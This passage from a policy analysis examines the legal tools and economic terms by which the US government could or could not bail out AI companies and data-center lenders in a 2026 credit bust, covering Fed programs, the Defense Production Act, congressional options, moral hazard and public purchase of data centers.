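The Fed also started a program in March 2023 that lent to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds. It counted the bonds at face value, even though rising interest rates had lowered their market price. That was fairly safe because the government would repay them in full when they fell due. Data center borrowers, by contrast, may never repay their loans. Feeley reports that debt for Oracle's Jupiter campus has traded near 80 cents on the dollar. If the Fed lent a bank $18 billion against debt with a face value of $18 billion, its collateral would be worth only about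 $14.4 billion. The Fed would have to lend much less, as it would through its ordinary lending to banks.

Private credit funds and insurers are harder to help. The Fed could lend to investors who buy highly rated data center debt from them, but it couldn't legally replace the capital of a fund that had lost too much money.

### What the president can do without a new law

The White House can act faster than Congress, but it can only use powers and money that Congress has already granted. For example, an executive order can direct an agency to offer loans to data centers, but it can't fund the loans.

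The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the government has already started bailing out the industry. The research group lists tax credits, government purchases of AI, help with exports, direct investments and a July 2025 executive order that proposed financial support for data center projects. Some of this support is large, but most of it helps companies grow. It would be a bailout only if officials used it to keep a company from failing, and the legal limits on the support often make that difficult.

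The Defense Production Act comes closest to a general rescue power. It lets the president make or guarantee loans, or promise to buy goods that the country needs for defense. The president must normally find that the product is essential to national defense, that industry won't supply it in time without help, and that federal aid is the most practical solution. The act also bars guarantees meant mainly to prevent a bankruptcy, unless the president certifies that the failure would directly harm defense production. Officials considered using the act to rescue the Penn Central railroad in 1970, before Congress added that restriction.

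Under the Defense Production Act, the president could plausibly call advanced AI chips essential to defense, and perhaps also a model that runs on classified networks. It would be harder to show that industry can't supply computing power during a glut. Money is the bigger constraint. Congress added $1 billion for the act in 2025, less than a seventh of what CoreWeave had to repay in the 12 months from June 2026. The president can waive several of the act's limits in a national emergency but can't appropriate more money, and the act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them.

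The Defense Department has used the act to support other industries. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, a producer of rare earth metals, and guaranteed a minimum price for some of its output. A similar deal could give a neocloud capital and a guaranteed buyer. The government apparently hasn't yet used the act to finance a commercial AI data center.

The Energy Department can lend far more. In January 2026 it put its available lending authority at about $289 billion. Its loans must have a reasonable prospect of repayment, and they must finance energy projects, such as reopening a power plant or making the grid more reliable. Chips and data center buildings don't qualify.

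The department has already used this program to support AI infrastructure indirectly. In November 2025 it backed a $1 billion loan to the power company Constellation to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centers. Neither company was in danger of failing. A financially weak developer could benefit in the same way if a federal loan paid for the power plant beside its unfinished campus. But the department would have reason to doubt that the loan would be repaid if the plant's only customer were about to go bankrupt.

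**Government contracts** are possible only when an agency has a genuine use for the service and Congress has approved the money. Agencies must usually let companies compete, but they can choose one supplier without competition to keep it available for a national emergency. Another law lets them ease contract terms for a company that is essential to defense. These exceptions could justify paying a struggling developer of military AI more than the market price.

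Government contracts probably wouldn't be enough to rescue a company the size of OpenAI. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would cover less than two days of OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A purchase commitment large enough to reassure lenders would have to last for years, and agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided. Contracts could keep a smaller defense supplier in business, or pay for continued access to a bankrupt developer's models.

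**Shares in exchange for grants** became a tool in August 2025, when the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel was losing money and had fallen behind its competitors. The government used $5.7 billion in awarded but unpaid grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. It bought the shares at $20.47 each and took no board seat.

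The CHIPS Act requires recipients to build or expand semiconductor facilities in the United States. It doesn't expressly authorize the government to buy shares, so there is some doubt about whether buying them under the Act is legal. The government had also already promised Intel most of the money, so the share deal added less to Intel's finances than the headline figure.

This approach depends on having a grant to convert. Congress provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing, and the Commerce Department had awarded most of it before the Intel deal. CoreWeave, Oracle and OpenAI don't make chips in American factories and have no comparable grants. The government could try the same exchange with another chip maker, but it would need new money to take a large stake in a cloud company or model developer.

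### What would need Congress

Congress would have to approve any large loan, guarantee or share purchase for one AI company. The rescues of Lockheed and Chrysler each required a new law, while the rescue of General Motors used money Congress had already approved for TARP. Congress would also have to approve any new program to add capital to banks, insurers or credit funds, and any cash refunds for AI companies with losses.

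Congress could write the law broadly and let the Treasury choose the companies. It did this in March 2020, when it set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses critical to national security. The Treasury lent $700 million of that to the trucking company YRC, whose main claim to qualify was that it carried freight for the military. An AI company could make at least as strong a claim under similar wording.

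Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, and the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. A rescue bill would then need substantial Democratic support and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Most bills already needed votes from both parties in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 votes, so the larger change is that Democrats can now demand more in return for their votes.

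Divided government doesn't rule out a quick rescue. In 2008 a Republican president asked a Democratic Congress for TARP, the bank rescue program. The House rejected it by 228 votes to 205 on September 29, and share prices plunged. Four days later it passed a revised bill by 263 to 171, with Democrats supplying 172 of the votes in favor. But that vote was to save the banking system, and Congress would probably need to see AI losses spreading to banks or pensions before it moved as fast again.

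Feeley argues that Washington already treats computing power as strategic and won't let data centers shut down, so the public will end up backing the data centers' debt, as it did mortgages after 2008. But data centers could stay open without that backing, because a bankruptcy court can keep a working site running while its lenders take losses. Officials who also wanted to protect the lenders would have to find a legal way to pay them.

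### Which tools could reach which companies

| Group | Federal Reserve | Other help under current law | Help that would need Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | A bond program like those of 2020 | Contracts, and loans for power plants that serve them | Loans or share purchases, which they are unlikely to need |
| Nvidia | A bond program | Defense purchases of chips | A large loan or guarantee |
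| Oracle | A bond program, if it is still investment grade at the cutoff | Contracts for databases and cloud services | A loan to Oracle alone |
| CoreWeave, other neoclouds and developers | Indirect help, if the Fed revives credit markets | Small defense loans or purchases, and energy loans for power plants | Enough money to refinance their debt or finish their sites |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and other model developers | Almost none | Contracts, and defense aid if their models are essential | Money to honor computing contracts |
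| Banks | Ordinary and emergency loans against good collateral | Protection of uninsured deposits if a bank fails | New capital |
| Insurers and private credit funds | Loans to investors who buy their highly rated assets | An FDIC wind-down for some large firms, and state action for insurers | New capital |

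## Whether to rescue an AI company, and on what terms

Few people in Washington or the AI industry say openly that the government should rescue an AI company. OpenAI and the White House both ruled out a bailout in November 2025, and some of the industry's critics want Congress to reject one in advance. But lenders have reason to doubt such promises, and refusing all help could cost the public more than a limited rescue. The cost of a rescue depends most on whether lenders take losses.

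### What OpenAI and the White House said

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps governments would help finance its chips. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to a transcript in *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop, she answered "Exactly."

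Friar said a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more against the same assets. The extra borrowing is the riskier part for taxpayers. Suppose a campus costs 100. Without a guarantee, lenders provide 70 and the owners 30. With one, lenders provide 90 and the owners 10. If the campus later sells for 60, the owners lose 30 and the lenders 10 without the guarantee. With it, the owners lose 10 and taxpayers cover the lenders' loss of 30.

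Friar withdrew the remark within hours. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI", as Tangermann reported in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. Sacks said the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, and "If one fails, others will take its place." That is a good reason not to rescue a developer that has lost to its competitors. It is less convincing if investors stop funding all the developers at once, and it doesn't address the cloud companies and lenders that depend on them.

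Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also responded that day, writing that "taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He said OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, but he did not rule out other government help. He suggested that governments might build and own computing infrastructure, in which case "the upside of that should flow to the government as well", LexisNexis reported. OpenAI had also proposed wider federal support for AI infrastructure in a policy document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*.

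Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was not reassured. On November 18 she wrote to Sacks that companies had been known to "make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout" so that the economy doesn't crash (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025)).

Later that month Sacks posted that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards," he wrote. He then said he was "puzzled that anyone could interpret this post as supporting a bailout", according to The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (2026). Someone can fear a recession and still oppose a rescue, but a lender who read both posts could reasonably conclude that the first promise might not hold in a crisis.

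### Proposals for public ownership

In 2026 the debate turned to whether the public should own part of the AI companies. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, telling reporters, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", though Anthropic was not taking part (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half, and there was no legal mechanism for the plan (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

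By July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In the autumn, Trump was still undecided about whether the government should take a stake. "I might. Maybe I could do that," he told Time magazine (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

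At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.5 billion and a 50 percent stake $425 billion. The company would receive no money for donated shares, so the donation wouldn't be a bailout. It would give the public some of the gains if AI pays off, but it would give the government a large investment to protect, which could make a later rescue more likely.

### The case for refusing

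The Open Markets Institute, a research group that opposes monopolies, wants policymakers to prepare now to reject bailout requests. Matthew Scherer, who wrote *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* for the group, explained why in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026). A bank failure can stop healthy companies from paying their workers, but technology companies don't hold the deposits people use to pay bills or lend small businesses the money for wages. A technology company that fails can sell its assets or keep operating in Chapter 11. Scherer thinks this is true even of Nvidia and Alphabet.

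The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government, agrees that bankruptcy would remove the owners and leave the data centers and technology in place. Two of its staff also make a political case to Democrats in The American Prospect, arguing that voters punished Democrats who supported the 2008 bank rescue and that nearly half of Americans wrongly believed it began under President Obama. In November 2026 the group called on Democrats to reject public money for the industry "under any circumstance" (Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026)).

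A ban on rescues "under any circumstance" goes too far. In a general crisis there may be no private lender to finance a bankruptcy, as General Motors found in 2009. A small government loan could then keep data centers running while shareholders lost everything and lenders took losses. The ban would rule out even that loan, although the loan would help bring about the kind of bankruptcy the group wants.

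Scherer leaves more room for exceptions. He would use the existing federal procedure to wind down large financial companies, and would direct help to people harmed indirectly. For example, households could have to pay for power lines and plants that utilities built for data centers that later closed. He is open to a utility bailout or a bankruptcy that turns the utility into a customer-owned cooperative.

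Jason Furman, who advises OpenAI part-time, likewise thinks AI companies are not too big to fail and that policymakers could handle a mild recession with their usual tools. By late 2026, however, inflation had made it harder for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Congress could still support household incomes without saving OpenAI, though this would cost money.

### The case for helping

Sacks's warning about a recession contains the best economic argument for a rescue, though he denied arguing for one. A severe crash could reduce consumer spending by $400 billion to $1 trillion a year. If a $50 billion loan prevented a tenth of that loss, it would preserve $40 billion to $100 billion of spending in one year, and the government might also be repaid.

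It is hard to show that the loan would prevent the loss. AI shares would fall in a bust because investors expected lower profits, and lending to one company would not change those expectations. The loan might only delay the company's failure. The same $50 billion paid to households would support spending whether or not demand for AI recovered.

The national security argument for a rescue is that the military and other agencies increasingly depend on a few AI companies. New Consensus, a policy group, warns in *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* that the sudden failure of a large provider could disrupt public services, and that a hurried sale could pass valuable technology to foreign adversaries. Scherer replies that the military's most useful AI analyzes sensor data and helps with targeting, while most of the private money is going into large language models. He cites Navy restrictions on generative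 AI and a warning from Army War College professors that commanders rely on it too much. His argument is weaker now that the Defense Department has put large language models on its classified networks.

The government could instead protect the service without saving the company. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At its third-quarter volume, running the service for six months would cost about $5 billion even if no customer paid, while honoring its computing contracts would cost $71 billion in the first year alone. Six months might be too short for some classified systems, but even two years of service would cost much less than the contracts. Officials could also block a sale to a foreign buyer through a national security review, which costs almost nothing.

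### Subsidies and covert bailouts

Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, cited by Ramzanali, argue that "the federal government is already bailing out the AI industry" through subsidies and favorable policies.

Scherer borrows a distinction from the law professor Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as the 2008 bank rescue, and covert ones, which nobody calls bailouts. His main example of a covert bailout is a merger that competition authorities would normally block but allow because one company is failing. Airlines merged repeatedly after 2001, and Scherer argues that passengers got higher fares and worse service as a result. If regulators let Microsoft buy a failing OpenAI on similar grounds, the cost would not appear in the federal budget.

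Most of the support on AI Now's list goes to companies that are in no danger of failing. Such subsidies encourage different behavior than bailouts do. A company has a new reason to gamble if it will receive money only when it fails, but not if it will receive the same amount whether it succeeds or fails.

An ordinary subsidy can turn into a bailout. For example, an agency might buy more computing power from a supplier that was losing private customers, even though the agency's own needs hadn't changed. Outsiders should therefore watch whether support grows as a company weakens.

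### What an expected rescue costs

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when expecting someone else to bear the loss. It can begin long before the government spends anything, because lenders charge less if they expect a rescue.

Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of defaulting each year, and a lender would lose 60 percent of its loan in a default. The lender's average loss is 6 percent of the loan a year, so it charges about 6 percentage points more than it would charge a safe borrower. If it expects the government to repay it in half of all defaults, its average loss falls to 3 percent, and competition between lenders pushes the charge down to about 3 points. In general:

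**extra interest = chance of default × share of the loan lost × (1 − chance of rescue)**

On $100 billion of debt, the 3-point discount is a subsidy of $3 billion a year. Taxpayers bear the same cost on average. Assuming all the debt would default at once, they have a 5 percent chance each year of paying $60 billion and otherwise pay nothing. No budget shows this cost in advance, because the government hasn't formally promised anything.

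The discount also leads companies to build too much. With safe interest rates at 5 percent, the company in this example would pay 11 percent to borrow if lenders expected no rescue and 8 percent if they expected one. The expected rescue would therefore lead it to build a data center that earned 9 percent while customers were paying, even though that return is too low to compensate for the full risk.

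Lenders to the weakest AI companies don't seem to be counting on a rescue. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 14.5 percent in November, more than nine percentage points above Treasury bonds. The yields would have been much lower if most lenders had trusted a government guarantee, though we can't tell from them how likely lenders think a rescue is. Some analysts expect governments to help finance the industry's growth. Ramzanali notes that J.P. Morgan's forecast of how companies will pay for the buildout leaves $1.4 trillion under the heading "Need for Alternative Capital/Government".

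Banks receive public protection, but they pay for deposit insurance and must hold capital against losses. AI companies have neither obligation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* that these companies want freedom from regulation but may still seek federal guarantees.

### Why a promise never to rescue is hard to believe

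The simplest cure for moral hazard is a promise never to rescue anyone, but officials have a strong reason to break it in a crisis. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy four times as much as a rescue. The rescue looks cheaper at the time because the harm from breaking the promise, more reckless lending, comes years later and probably under different officials. Lenders can foresee this, so the promise does little to change the interest rates they charge.

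Past behavior gives them more reason to doubt the White House's no-bailout promise. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the government's list of systemically important institutions, but officials protected all its depositors in 2023. Sacks, who made the promise, had left his post by August 2026. When Nvidia's shares fell in November, Trump intervened to get Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive, calling him "a national treasure". *Trump's push to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Reklaitis, 2026) reports that Trump said the directors were much easier to persuade after the sell-off had worsened.

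That intervention used no public money, so it is weak evidence that Trump would approve a loan. But it shows that a fall in AI shares can lead the president to intervene in a company's affairs. Critics across the political spectrum objected. The libertarian Cato Institute published *The President Has No Business Picking Nvidia's CEO* (DeHaven, 2026), and *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an expert who described the administration's dealings with companies as "chaotic state capitalism".

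Governments sometimes refuse to rescue a failing company, as the US government did with Lehman Brothers in 2008, leaving its lenders with losses. A law against AI bailouts would be harder to abandon than a promise made on social media, since Congress would have to repeal it in public. But Congress created the 2008 bank rescue within three weeks of Lehman's failure, so a determined majority could repeal the law quickly.

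Reducing the damage from a failure is a more reliable way to make the promise believable. If preparation cut that damage from 200 to 40, it would be less than the rescue's cost of 50, and officials would have no reason to break their word. Agencies could approve a second AI supplier in advance. Lenders could hold more capital, and data center owners could agree beforehand on who would run their sites in a bankruptcy.

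Scherer also suggests "speed bankruptcy", an idea he attributes to Joseph Stiglitz and other economists, including some libertarians. Shareholders would lose everything overnight, and bondholders and other unsecured creditors would become the new owners before panic could spread. This would suit a company whose main problem is debt. CoreWeave's interest bill is running at about $3.4 billion a year, and exchanging debt for shares would remove part of it. Speed bankruptcy would do little for OpenAI, whose losses come mainly from computing costs and which has little ordinary debt to exchange.

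### Lending to solvent companies

The best-known terms for a government rescue come from the British journalist Walter Bagehot. In *Lombard Street* (1873), he argued that in a panic a central bank should lend freely, at a high interest rate and against good collateral. Modern versions of his rule also require the borrower to be solvent. The high rate encourages companies to try private lenders first and to repay the government quickly.

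CoreWeave shows how hard the solvency test would be to apply. In June 2026, its accounts showed about $55 billion in property, equipment, cash and unpaid customer bills. It owed roughly $45 billion to lenders, suppliers and others, excluding leases and prepayments. It was solvent by that measure, but the margin would have disappeared if its property and equipment would have sold for 21 percent less than the accounts showed.

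Suppose Congress had authorized a one-year loan of $7.5 billion, about what CoreWeave would have needed to pay its debts and existing bills from June without new financing. If the loan charged 10 percent and the government borrowed at 5 percent, taxpayers would gain $375 million when CoreWeave repaid. If CoreWeave defaulted and taxpayers recovered half the principal, they would lose at least $3.75 billion. Taxpayers would therefore break even only if more than nine in ten such borrowers repaid. The loan would protect CoreWeave's lenders, suppliers and shareholders, which is acceptable only if the company is solvent.

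### Who takes the loss at an insolvent company

Bagehot's rule offers nothing to an insolvent company, so a government that helps one must decide who bears the loss. Suppose a company owes 100 and has no assets except data centers worth 60. The government could:

- pay off 40 of the debt and let the shareholders keep the company
- pay off 40 of the debt and take all the shares
- lend 10 to keep the data centers running in bankruptcy, with a right to be repaid first
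- buy the data centers from the bankruptcy court for 60

The table shows the public's eventual gain or loss, ignoring interest and running costs.

| Terms | Data centers fall to 30 | They stay at 60 | They double to 120 | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off debt, shareholders stay | −40 | −40 | −40 | Lenders and shareholders |
| Pay off debt, take the shares | −40 | −40 | +20 | Lenders |
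| Lend in bankruptcy | 0 | 0 | 0 | The service and its customers |
| Buy the data centers | −30 | 0 | +60 | Computing power for public use |

Taking the shares improves the public's result only if the data centers regain their value. If values stay low, the 40 is still lost, because the money has already gone to lenders. Even so, asking for shares is much better than asking for nothing. Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies but argues that any financial relief should bring public benefits such as shares.

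Making shareholders lose first discourages owners from gambling on a rescue, but it too saves little money, because an insolvent company's shares are worth little. The public avoids the loss of 40 only if lenders bear it. Those lenders could then fail or stop lending to others, in which case the government can support banks directly and leave the AI company in bankruptcy.

**Limits on pay** cost the public nothing and save little, but they can preserve public support for a rescue and give executives a reason to avoid asking for one. In March 2009, AIG's plan to pay about $165 million in bonuses caused a national outcry, although the bonuses were less than 0.1 percent of the government's peak commitment to the company. At a model developer, the limits should apply only to senior executives. If they covered researchers too, many of the people who made the company worth saving might leave within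 weeks.

### Buying the data centers instead

Ramzanali proposes instead letting the companies fail and buying some of their data centers for a public cloud. Neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles might have to sell sites cheaply in court-ordered auctions. Congress could authorize federally funded research centers, chiefly the Energy Department's national laboratories, to buy the sites, and state computing centers could bid too. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that already gives researchers access to commercial and public computers, could then share out the new capacity.

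This would protect research that companies might stop funding in a crash and keep some sites in use. The owners would get nothing unless the sale price exceeded the debts. Lenders would get only the sites' market value, provided the government didn't overpay. Ramzanali warns public buyers not to push up the price. On a one-gigawatt campus that cost $41 billion to build, each extra 10 cents paid per dollar of construction cost would give lenders another $4 billion.

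At 30 cents on the dollar, the government would pay about $12 billion for the campus, and running and re-equipping it would cost more than that in just over two years. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $0.5 billion a year at full use, and replacing the $27 billion of computing equipment every five years would add $5.4 billion a year at today's prices. A 100-megawatt site would cost a tenth as much and might suit researchers better. The government could also keep using the old chips, but the public cloud would gradually fall behind commercial ones.

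A more ambitious plan from New Consensus would convert failed AI companies that are systemically important into public research utilities and charge the industry for the conversion. The government would pay only for physical assets and proven technology, not for expected growth. This would prevent it from paying bubble prices, though even physical assets can be worth much less than they cost.

The industry charge could raise less just when the government needed it most. A 1 percent levy on the hyperscalers' investment would raise about $8 billion a year at 2026 investment levels. If a bust halved that investment, the levy would raise $4 billion, less than the yearly upkeep of a single one-gigawatt campus. So the government would have to start collecting it while the companies were still building.
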